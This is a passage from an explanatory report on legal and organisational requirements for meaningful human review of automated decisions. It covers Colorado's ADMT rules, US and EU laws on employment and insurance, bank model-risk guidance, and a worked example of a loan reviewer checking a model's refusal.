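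Within thirty days of the decision, the lender must tell the applicant in plain language what it decided, what part the system played and what rights she has. The lender can combine this notice with the notices it already sends under federal credit law, as long as the combined notice includes everything Colorado requires.

The applicant can then ask for instructions on how to obtain and correct the personal data the lender used. She has the right to correct facts, such as her income, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

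The statute defines meaningful human review by describing the reviewer. The company has to designate a person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and that person must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it, and the principal factors behind it.

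The act requires developers to give deployers information about a system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for meaningful human review. The reviewer does not need the source code or other trade secrets.

This reviewer has considerably more power than one who can only veto, since she can grant the loan or change its terms. But Colorado's review is an appeal, so it doesn't help applicants who never send in the form.

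The requirement to consider primary evidence probably does the most to help reviewers catch errors. "Primary" presumably means the bank statements and payslips, not the model's interpretation of them. If the model counted a one-off redundancy payment as regular salary, and then counted its absence as a sudden loss of income, a reviewer who sees only the score and its principal factors will find "unstable income" and agree. She has to open the bank statements to see the mistake. The duty not to default to the output is harder to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the system after thinking about it gives the same answer as one who agrees automatically.

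### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The act required the attorney general to adopt rules on how this right works. The department filed a draft on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It issued a revised draft on 6 October and adopted the rules on 19 November.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, went well beyond the statute:

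- **Independence.** Whenever feasible, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under the person who did.
- **No steering.** Upper management could not influence the result, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation.
- **No automated help.** ADMT could not assist in the review.
- **Time limit.** The company had 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review and reply.
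- **Pause.** Where possible, the company had to suspend the adverse outcome until the review was over.
- **Records.** The company had to keep a record of each review, including the reviewer's identity and reasons.

The six points above come from the August scheme, and the adopted rules may differ. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that the October draft changed the standards for reviewers and the structure of the consumer rights. An account of the adopted rules by the National Law Review (2026) confirms two other parts of the August scheme: a list of factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable, and a burden of proof on companies that decline a review. It mentions none of the six points, so a company building a review process would need to check each one in the adopted text.

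Without them, the statute would still partly require freedom from steering, since a reviewer whose manager tells her to confirm every refusal does not have authority to override in any ordinary sense. It would not require independence, because it refers only to an individual whom the company designates, who could be the person who refused the loan. The ban on defaulting to the system's output would not obviously stop a reviewer from using a second AI tool to summarise the file.

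The section that creates the right has no equivalent to the time limit or the pause. Without a deadline in the rules, a company could take four months over a review and argue that it had provided the opportunity. The act requires companies to keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance, but leaves them considerable freedom over what to record about a review.

Some of the August proposals would have been difficult to apply. Pausing a decision during a review makes sense when a company ends something, such as a lease or an open credit line, because the person can keep it in the meantime. It makes little sense for a new loan, because suspending the refusal does not give the applicant any money, and the lender is unlikely to pay out before the review ends.

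The ban on automated help was also hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which described two ways of reviewing a decision. If the system seemed to have malfunctioned, the company could correct it and use it to make the decision again. If the system had considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would look at further evidence from the applicant.

The reviewer was to choose whichever of the two could change the outcome. That choice matters a great deal in one of the draft's examples, where a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till and the system refuses her. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence.

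That seems inconsistent with the statute, under which a meaningful reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence. A system can also work as designed on a credit record that contains someone else's debt. At the lender, this sort of review might find wrong refusals caused by faulty software, but it would confirm those caused by bad data unless the applicant knew enough to point out the error. The draft did propose that companies tell people the principal reasons for a decision and let them send evidence with their request, which would have helped better-informed applicants.

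### What "commercially reasonable" means

The statute does not define "commercially reasonable". The August draft proposed seven considerations, none decisive by itself: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the outcome was reversible, how useful it would be to examine the primary evidence, the company's size and capacity, the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The National Law Review's account of the adopted rules lists harm, cost, feasibility and qualified staff among the factors, and adds that a company declining a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

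The lender would struggle to meet that burden. Suppose 100 refused applicants ask for a review each month, each review takes twenty minutes, and a reviewer costs $45 an hour. The reviews would cost about $1,500 a month. If the applicants who ask are typical of everyone refused, ten of them should have had the loan, so the lender would spend $150 for each mistake it corrects. That expense is hard to call unreasonable for a company that makes 10,000 credit decisions a month.

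The figures change if the reviewer needs to audit the model, which could take specialists weeks and cost more than the loan was worth. But one audit may settle the same question for hundreds of applicants, so it seems fairer to spread the cost over them than to charge it all to the first person who complains.

The August draft presumed that review was commercially reasonable if the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, unless the company showed that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The department's example was a low-income tenant whose landlord does not renew her lease because a system predicts that she will not pay. The system's data include alleged breaches of her rental agreement, but investigations have cleared her of some of them. Running the system again would not help because it has no information about the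 investigations, so the reviewer has to read the information she sends.

The statute's definition of meaningful human review leaves little room for a company to offer a smaller review when a full one costs too much, although the phrase "to the extent" could be read to allow it. If someone looks at the case for two minutes and never opens the evidence, the review does not meet that definition, and the company has in effect declined to provide meaningful human review.

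Businesses objected to the cost of the rules as a whole. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that parts of the October draft were unworkable in practice and that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published. The timing complaint is fair, because the department adopted the rules 43 days before the act takes effect, and a company cannot recruit and train reviewers for a standard that keeps changing. The cost complaint is weaker as applied to human review, since the statute already excuses companies from reviews that are not commercially reasonable.

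### Who can enforce the Colorado act

Only the Colorado attorney general can enforce the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue. According to the National Law Review, each violation can cost a company up to $20,000, but the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The National Law Review says this cure period ends on 1 January 2030, whereas Barnes & Thornburg says it lasts through 2030.

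If the lender ignored 100 review requests in January and each counted as a violation, it would face penalties of up to $2 million. But it might instead receive a notice, carry out the reviews within 60 days and pay nothing. By then some applicants would have borrowed elsewhere or lost the car they wanted to buy. Companies that fear an expensive mistake in their first months have good reason to want a cure period, but it also benefits companies that wait to see whether anyone complains before complying.

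Crenshaw wanted this protection to go further. He asked the department to say that "knowing" and "repeated" violations meant systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. He was also unhappy with the department's assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", because it does not bind future enforcement decisions. Consumers also have reason to dislike the assurance, since a lender that merely neglects its reviews might conclude that it is safe. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October.

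A court order currently prevents even the attorney general from enforcing the act. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier version of the law. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, which would be until 17 December, to ask the federal court to block the act. The attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, and then only if the court has not blocked it. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may not file.

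The order limits enforcement but does not change the act's start date. From 1 January 2027, a refused applicant can request a review, and the lender must provide one if doing so is commercially reasonable. But only the attorney general can enforce this right, so the applicant has no way under the act to compel a review until the restriction ends.

### Discipline and dismissal at work

Colorado's review comes after the decision, which may be too late for someone who has lost a job. California's SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, applies before the decision by barring employers from using uncorroborated AI output to discipline or dismiss a worker.

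If a warehouse system reports that a worker was idle for three hours, a manager who reads the report, finds it plausible and signs the warning letter has reviewed the output but not corroborated it. Corroboration has to come from another source, such as the shift log, a supervisor, or the worker, who may explain that her scanner was broken. A second score computed from the same scanner data should not count, since it would repeat the fault.

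This approach focuses on evidence, while most laws on human review focus on the reviewer. That makes it easier to judge later whether a review was real, because it is difficult to prove that a manager thought independently but fairly easy to ask what she had in front of her besides the system's report. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it had no good answer to a similar question.

Employers can object that investigating every flag before acting takes time and may leave a dangerous worker in place for longer. The strength of this objection depends on how much corroboration is enough, and a careful employer would want some anyway before acting on a serious accusation. A worker who receives a dismissal letter signed by a manager has no reason to ask whether anyone corroborated the accusation unless she learns that it came from a system. How well such a right protects her therefore depends on her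 access to the file, or a labour inspector's willingness to ask for it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a firmer rule for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and Uber drivers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also ensure that its overseers have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Workers can request a review and must receive a written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate them.

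The rule also covers temporary suspensions, like those at issue in the Dutch fine against Uber. Platforms will say that they need to act quickly when an account is being used for fraud, and they will need staff on duty at night and at weekends. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A rider's protection will depend on her country's inspectors and courts, including whether they accept a click as a human decision.

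### Denials that only a doctor can make

Some states require a human to make certain health insurance decisions, rather than only giving a reviewer power over the system's decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether treatment is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

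Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each claim or prior authorisation individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI system.

The Arizona wording is the weaker of the two. A director who reads the system's recommendation and glances at the chart has not relied "solely" on the recommendation, so the same argument can be made here as under Article 22. The word "individually" does at least rule out approving denials in bulk.

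Both laws let insurers approve care without a doctor's review. If the software finds that a knee operation meets the insurer's criteria, the insurer can approve it within seconds. SB 1120 prohibits software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. One sentence in the law could be read to require a doctor for approvals too, because an approval is also a determination of medical necessity. But it would be strange to read a law meant to protect patients as making them wait for a doctor to confirm an approval.

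There are good reasons to require a doctor's review only for denials. A patient who is wrongly denied may go without treatment and get worse, and many people never appeal. When the software wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for something it need not have covered, and it has the data and the motive to find the mistake itself. Reviewing only denials also saves a lot of doctors' time. Suppose an insurer had the lender's caseload of 10,000 requests a month, with 2,000 recommended denials, and each review took twenty minutes. Reviewing every request would take 3,333 hours a month instead of 667, and patients with straightforward requests would wait longer for the same answer.

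The difference in cost also affects what the insurer does. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a twenty-minute review costs $50, so the insurer will probably approve a $40 blood test rather than pay to contest it. This mostly benefits patients, although it can lead to unnecessary tests and, eventually, higher premiums. When a treatment is expensive, denying it can save more than the review costs, and the insurer has reason to make each review as short as it can. One doctor working 160 hours a month on 2,000 denials would have less than five minutes for each. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a physician's signature can become as much of a formality as the lender's batch approval.

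Giving doctors control over denials also leaves some harm undetected. An insurer's software might readily approve a treatment for some patients but send similar requests from others to a doctor. Each denial could be medically defensible, yet the second group would wait longer and face more refusals. A doctor who sees only the flagged files cannot notice this difference between the groups.

The laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity, so software can still reject a claim because the patient's cover has lapsed. State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which federal law governs. A patient who suspects that no doctor read her file usually has to go through the insurer's appeal process and an outside medical review, which can reverse the denial without establishing how the insurer made it.

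### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer | Power | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | Use of a high-risk system | People with competence, training, authority and support | Override or reverse an output; stop the system | While the system is in use; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines on the company; no right to individual review |
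| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A match from remote biometric identification | At least two qualified people, checking separately | Withhold confirmation, which blocks any action | Before anyone acts on the match | Fines on the company |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that ADMT materially influenced, and a request | A trained person whom the company designates | Approve, modify or override | After the decision; check the adopted rules for a deadline | Reconsideration; only the attorney general can enforce |
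| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based on a system's output | The employer, which needs corroboration | Decline to act on the output | Before the sanction; from July 2027 | An uncorroborated output cannot justify the sanction |
| Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension or termination of a worker's account | A human decision-maker; on request, a further review | Take the decision; correct it after review | Before the decision; written reply to a review request within two weeks | Correction or compensation |
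| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Make the decision | Before the denial | Regulatory action; appeal and outside medical review |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Denial of a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary | The insurer's medical director | Refuse to approve the denial | Before the denial | Appeal and outside review |

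## Who holds the authority to block, advise and escalate

Only the two health insurance laws require the reviewer to belong to a particular profession. The other laws mostly set conditions for the reviewer's powers and training, as Article 26(2) of the AI Act does, and let the organisation choose the person. The lender could choose anyone from the clerk who opens the file to the board, and must decide who may block a refusal, who may stop the model, and who may only advise or report.

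### The three lines model

Many companies, and most large banks, divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in its present form in 2020. The first line runs the business and manages its risks. At the lender, this means the reviewers, their managers and the head of credit. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

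A case reviewer does first-line work even if she works in the compliance department, because confirming a refusal is part of lending. If a compliance officer confirms refusals, she can't also check them independently. Suppose she wrongly believes that the lender's policy excludes income during parental leave, and confirms forty refusals on that ground. When she later checks that month's refusals, she will report no problem with these forty, however honest and careful she is, because they follow the policy as she understands it. A colleague who took no part in the decisions might share her misunderstanding, but would at least give the lender a second chance to find it.

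The separation has exceptions. A bank's money laundering officer usually belongs to the second line, yet she decides whether to report a suspicious customer to the authorities. The Institute's model also allows companies to combine first-line and second-line roles. The lender could therefore give a compliance officer a veto, as long as it accepts that she then takes part in lending decisions and has someone else check those cases. In a small firm, that person might have to be an outside auditor.

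### The data protection officer

The data protection officer (DPO) has strong legal protection but very little power. The GDPR does not require every organisation to have one, but a lender that scores thousands of people a month probably needs one. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer* (2016), requires the organisation to involve her properly and in good time in everything that concerns personal data, and to give her the resources and access she needs. The organisation may not instruct her on how to perform her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. According to *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, she reports directly to the highest level of management.

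Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the data protection officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, and deals with the regulator. *Tasks of the Data Protection Officer* explains that officers have no power to give instructions or enforce the law. They also have no duty to report infringements to the regulator on their own initiative.

Suppose the lender's DPO looks at how the batch reviewer works and concludes that the lender is taking solely automated decisions without a valid exception. She can tell the head of credit, and if he disagrees she can tell the chief executive, but she can't make either of them stop. If they carry on and a regulator fines the lender, she is not personally responsible, because the EU regulators' *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* place that responsibility on the organisation. Management would be wise to record why it rejected her advice,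 since a regulator will probably ask.

The DPO is more useful advising the lender on how human review should work than holding a veto over individual loan decisions. Article 38(6) of the GDPR allows her to have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interests, and in 2023 the CJEU held that a conflict may exist if those duties lead her to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data. Deciding individual loan files does not obviously do that, because she would be applying criteria that other people chose. But she also has to judge whether the lender's human review is real, so she would be judging her own work. The ban on instructions covers only her tasks as DPO, so the head of credit could presumably direct her handling of loan files as he would any other reviewer's.

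EU institutions follow a separate regulation on these points, which the EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) interprets.

Somewhat oddly, the GDPR protects the DPO, who can't block a refusal, but gives no similar protection to the reviewer, who can. The Polish employment advisors had the power to override, but their managers discouraged them from using it. The lender can promise in its own policy that no reviewer will be punished for a good-faith veto, much as the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to protect their overseers.

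### Effective challenge in US banks

Management can ignore a data protection officer's advice. US bank regulators have long wanted the people who test a bank's models to carry more weight than that, an idea they call "effective challenge". Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, says it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator, who tests a model and its assumptions, needs a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough standing to get them fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch date has poor incentives. One with no statistical training may miss a fault in a complex model, and a junior one may find a fault but be unable to get it fixed before the model goes live.

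On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Effective challenge now requires appropriate expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The competence and influence requirements are almost unchanged, but independence has replaced incentives. Incentives still appear in the governance section, which warns of conflicts between the groups that develop models and those that validate them.

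The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that regulators now put less emphasis on validators' independence. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, discussed separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers in some detail. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". This has some merit, because a separate department can still do poor work, and a small bank may not be able to afford one. But an examiner can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review. A bank can now merge the two teams to save money and claim that its reviews are as good as before, which the examiner would find hard to verify.

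The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The regulators have said they won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, predicts that examiners will still ask banks about their effective challenge. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though it was labelled guidance.

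The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. If the lender were a large US bank, its scoring model would probably be covered, but an agent that read bank statements and drafted the refusals would not. The OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems in November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need enough skill, information and time, and the power to refuse, change or stop what the system is about to do. A high volume of approvals may also undermine the reviewer's oversight, it says. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four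 risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

Effective challenge applies to the model. A validator who shows that the model penalises parental leave may get it changed, but she has no say over an individual refusal that a reviewer is considering. The 2011 test of competence, influence and incentive is still a quick way to assess a case reviewer. The lender's batch reviewer has been trained and may remove any name, so she has some competence and influence. If her manager measures her by the number of names she clears, she has no incentive to use them.

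### One reviewer or two

The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that high-stakes decisions may need a second reviewer. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how disagreements between the two are resolved. Suppose one reviewer blocks 150 of the lender's 200 wrong refusals and mistakenly blocks 50 of the 1,800 correct ones. Suppose also that a second reviewer is equally accurate and that her mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

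| Rule | Wrong refusals blocked, of 200 | Correct refusals blocked, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 150 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, either can block | About 188 | About 99 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to block | About 113 | About 1 |

Under the third rule, adding a reviewer leaves more applicants wrongly refused than before. A lender can adopt this rule without noticing, by asking for a second signature whenever a reviewer disagrees with the model. This feels like extra care and adds relatively little work, because the second reviewer reads only the 200 files that the first one blocked. At twenty minutes a file, that takes 67 hours. Under the second rule, she reads the 1,800 files that the first reviewer confirmed, which takes 600 hours.

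Few lenders will pay for 600 hours, so a reasonable compromise is to have a second person read the confirmed refusals where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those for the largest loans. This second reviewer should reach her own conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's.

Whether a two-person rule protects someone depends on which outcome would hurt them. Uber required two members of its fraud team to agree before closing a driver's account, which protected drivers because either member could keep the account open. However, the rule did not help Uber in court without evidence that the two had investigated.

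### Inside or outside the business line

Reviewers inside the credit department know the products and can ask colleagues why an application looks odd. They also share the department's targets, which can distort their decisions in either direction. A manager whose bonus depends on loan volume will welcome even unjustified vetoes of refusals. If the bonus depends on keeping defaults low, the manager will probably see each veto as a future loss.

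Moving the reviewers out of the department removes some of this pressure, but they see fewer loans and may defer to the model because its output appears to draw on more information than they have. The lender would also have to pay for more training. I am wary of treating the reviewers' location as decisive.

 

It matters more who sets the reviewer's workload, assesses her performance and decides her pay. The lender can keep her in the credit department and give those three decisions to someone with no sales or default target. The independence rule in Colorado's August draft had a similar aim.

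### Reversing a veto

If a manager can undo a veto without telling anyone, the reviewer is in effect only giving advice. Suppose the lender's reviewer blocks 200 refusals in a month, 150 of them wrong and 50 correct, and her manager reverses half the vetoes in each group. Seventy-five wrong refusals then go out, in addition to the 50 wrong ones she missed, but a log that counts only vetoes would still show 200.

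The lender needs a way to reverse vetoes, because 50 of the first reviewer's were mistakes. It could let a senior underwriter outside her team, with no sales or default target, reverse them, and require him to read the file first. Reversing a veto lets the software's refusal take effect, so he becomes the human whose involvement counts under Article 22. If he reverses forty vetoes working only from a list of names, those refusals are probably solely automated again, even though the first reviewer read every page. The same is true if the software cancels a veto because nobody has dealt with it for thirty days.

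The record of a reversal should leave the original veto as the reviewer wrote it and add a new entry with:

- the name of the person who reversed it, and the date;
- what he looked at besides the score;
- which of the reviewer's reasons he rejected, and why;
- any information that she did not have.

The reviewer should get a copy so that she can learn from it and object if she disagrees. If she thinks the reversal breaks the law, she can take it to the compliance officer. If she only disagrees about the applicant's income, the underwriter's decision stands, since otherwise the file could go back and forth for weeks.

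Reviewers need to give reasons for confirming a system's decision as well as for vetoing it. DLA Piper warns that a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it. If a veto requires a written paragraph and a confirmation only one click, a tired reviewer will confirm. The lender could ask for two sentences of explanation in both cases.

Someone should also review the reversals as a group. Orrick notes that the new US guidance drops SR 11-7's detailed discussion of override analysis, the study of cases where staff depart from a model's output. The lender should still keep the practice. If the underwriter upholds nearly every veto involving parental leave, the model probably needs fixing. If he reverses nearly all of them, either he or the reviewers have misunderstood the policy.

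### The lender's authority table

The division below would work for the lender. A smaller firm could combine some of the roles, provided that nobody checks their own decisions.

| Role | Line | Power over one case | Power over the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | First | Blocks a refusal or grants the loan | Reports suspected faults to the head of credit |
| Team manager | First | Assigns files; cannot reverse a veto | Holds all refusals for up to a day |
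| Senior underwriter | First | Reverses a veto, with written reasons | Reports patterns |
| Head of credit | First | None | Suspends the model |
| Compliance officer | Second | Advises; can send a file back for a fresh review | Holds all refusals if she suspects a breach of the law |
| Data protection officer | Second | Advises | Advises; reports to top management |
| Validation team | Second | None | Suspends the model if it breaches a limit agreed in advance; otherwise recommends changes |
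| Internal audit | Third | None | Reports to the board |
| Chief operating officer | Senior management | None | Suspends or restarts the model |
| Board | Governing body | None | Sets the limits; can withdraw permission to use the model |

Senior executives have no power over individual cases. If a chief operating officer could grant loans, sooner or later a friend whose application the model had rejected would ask her to intervene. She would also have too little time to read files properly, and her job is to make sure that the reviewers have enough time to do so.

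Several people can stop the model, but only the chief operating officer can restart it, and only after hearing from compliance and the validators. This prevents a head of credit who is behind on his targets from suspending the model to satisfy compliance and restarting it himself the next day.

The power to hold only refusals exists because stopping the model completely would delay every applicant. The lender handles about 330 applications a day, and the model recommends accepting about 270 of them. Holding only the refusals delays about 67 people, about seven of whom should have had the loan. If the fault also makes the model accept people who can't repay, the lender will have to stop it completely.

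US examiners have started to ask whether banks have controls such as "kill switches", according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October they were also asking whether humans remain involved in key decisions and how banks can shut down autonomous systems. DLA Piper also asks how quickly someone can pause the system. If the only people with that power are asleep or on holiday, the system may keep running until they are back at work, so each of them needs a deputy.

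### Who answers for a wrong decision

The lender has to answer for its decisions under the GDPR and for its oversight under the AI Act, however it divides these powers. Buying the model from a software firm changes little. Greenberg Traurig reports that, under the OCC's framework, outsourcing generally leaves the bank accountable for the risks of using the system. The lender may be able to recover money from the software firm under their contract.

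Inside the lender, the easiest person to blame is the reviewer, because her name is on the refusal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the system, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Much of the blame went to the operators who had relied on the light.

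Gaube and colleagues describe oversight structures that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The lender's batch reviewer is in this position. If she confirms a wrong refusal after six seconds, the lender can produce a record with her name and the time on it, although her manager set the pace and the software firm chose what appeared on her screen.

A reviewer can still be to blame. If she had twenty minutes, the bank statements and the freedom to grant the loan, and she confirmed the refusal without opening the file, the mistake is largely hers. Before blaming a reviewer, the lender should establish whether she could have found the error with the information she had, whether she had time to look, and whether she could have blocked the refusal without getting into trouble. The batch reviewer didn't have time to look. She might still deserve some criticism if she knew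 the work was impossible and never told anyone, but much less if she had seen the last person who complained get punished for it.

There is still a good argument for naming someone. When a committee approves a process, each member can assume another has read the papers. A named person has a reason to read them, and a regulator or court knows whom to question. Removing names from decisions to protect reviewers would also make it harder to identify those who don't do their job.

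The argument is strongest for people who control the conditions of the review. At the lender, the chief operating officer, unlike the batch reviewer, can hire four more reviewers or slow the queue. UK financial regulators can take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area of responsibility and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In the US, the OCC's framework envisages that banks may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

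An executive who expects to take the blame may protect herself by collecting more signatures from subordinates. The lender can make this less useful by recording, next to the reviewer's name on each refusal, how long the reviewer had, what information she could see, and who set those limits. If the record shows that she had six seconds and saw only a score, the manager who allowed six seconds has to explain why.

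## Conducting a review and deciding what to flag

A reviewer who has six seconds and sees only a score can do little but agree with it. With about fifteen minutes and the applicant's documents, she can review the case properly. She receives the case, examines the primary evidence, reads the model's output, compares the two, chooses a response, gives reasons and records what she did. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop for overseers in general, who monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

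### One application from start to finish

Suppose an applicant asks the lender for €9,000 over three years to replace her car, and the model recommends refusing her. The reviewer first checks that the documents belong to this applicant, that nothing is missing, and that she doesn't know the applicant personally. Systems sometimes attach a result to the wrong person. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority published its final guidance that July, which may differ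 from the draft in some details.

The reviewer then reads the application, twelve months of bank statements and the payslips. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers reviews that people request after an automated decision. It asks organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and to ensure the reviewer considers any new evidence from the person. The reviewer in this case needs the same material before a refusal. She also needs to be free to consider facts that the model was not given, because the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a decision may otherwise still count as solely automated. In this file, the payslips show that the applicant was on parental leave from January to May and has earned €2,900 a month since June.

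Asking for or displaying more information can have drawbacks. The Dutch draft points out that people can experience a request for further details as negative, and the EDPS suggests that screens should mask sensitive data the reviewer does not need. For example, the lender's software could hide a clinic's name on a bank statement but still show the amount.

The reviewer now opens the model's output. The applicant scored 54, below the cut-off of 60, and the two main reasons listed are an average income of €2,150 a month and a five-month break in employment. Without the cut-off and the reasons, the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the 54. The EDPS also recommends displaying a confidence score. This usually describes how certain the model is given the data it received, so it can be very high even when the output is wrong because somebody mistyped the salary.

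The reviewer tests the output by looking for a document that supports each reason. The average income is arithmetically correct, since the applicant received €1,100 a month during her leave, but the lender's policy is to use the current salary of anyone who has returned to work. The stated break in employment is wrong because her contract continued throughout her leave.

The reviewer must also check whether the mistakes affect the result. The lender caps loan repayments at 20% of income, and this applicant would repay €500 a month on all her loans. That is 23% of €2,150 but only 17% of €2,900, so she should get the loan. If the repayments had also exceeded 20% of her correct income, the reviewer would have corrected the file and confirmed the refusal for a different reason.

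This review could have failed in several ways. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals, which requires that the information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The lender might not have collected the payslips, the reviewer might have missed them on page 40 of a badly scanned file, or she might have mistaken the leave for unemployment. Training could help her interpret the leave correctly, but it would not supply missing payslips.

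The reviewer grants the loan and writes down why. She cites the payslips and the policy, because "Score not supported" would not help a colleague who has to check the case later. When she confirms a refusal, the applicant needs reasons too. According to the ICO's draft, someone refused a loan by an automated system might need to know what data it used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. In an example about family aid, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), adds that the system should be able to show a refused family the conditions under which they would have qualified.

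### Whether to form a view before seeing the score

In the example, the reviewer read the documents before the output. This order helps guard against anchoring, people's tendency to hold on to the first piece of information they receive. A reviewer who has already seen "refuse, 54" may read the bank statements looking for reasons to refuse. The Dutch draft cites research in which assessors were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score. It also warns that a red score can suggest fraud where there is none.

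In its draft, the Dutch authority describes a technique called cognitive forcing, in which an assessor makes several decisions before the algorithm contributes and someone then compares the two sets of results. The authority presents this mainly as a way to test whether assessors have enough room for their own judgment, and does not ask them to do it in every case.

Hiding the score would help less than expected at the lender, because every file in the queue is a recommended refusal and the reviewer knows this before she opens it. The Dutch draft suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. If the lender mixed 200 recommended acceptances into the 2,000 refusals, the reviewer could no longer be certain of the model's recommendation, but guessing "refuse" would still be right 91% of the time. The extra files would be more useful for finding loans that the lender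 should not have made.

Forming a view first also has drawbacks. A reviewer can become attached to her first impression and dismiss a good reason the model found. The Dutch authority notes that people sometimes trust an algorithm too little, even when they know it is more accurate than they are. In some work, a reviewer can hardly form an independent view. A bank employee looking at one payment cannot tell that it belongs to a fraud involving hundreds of accounts unless the system shows her the other payments.

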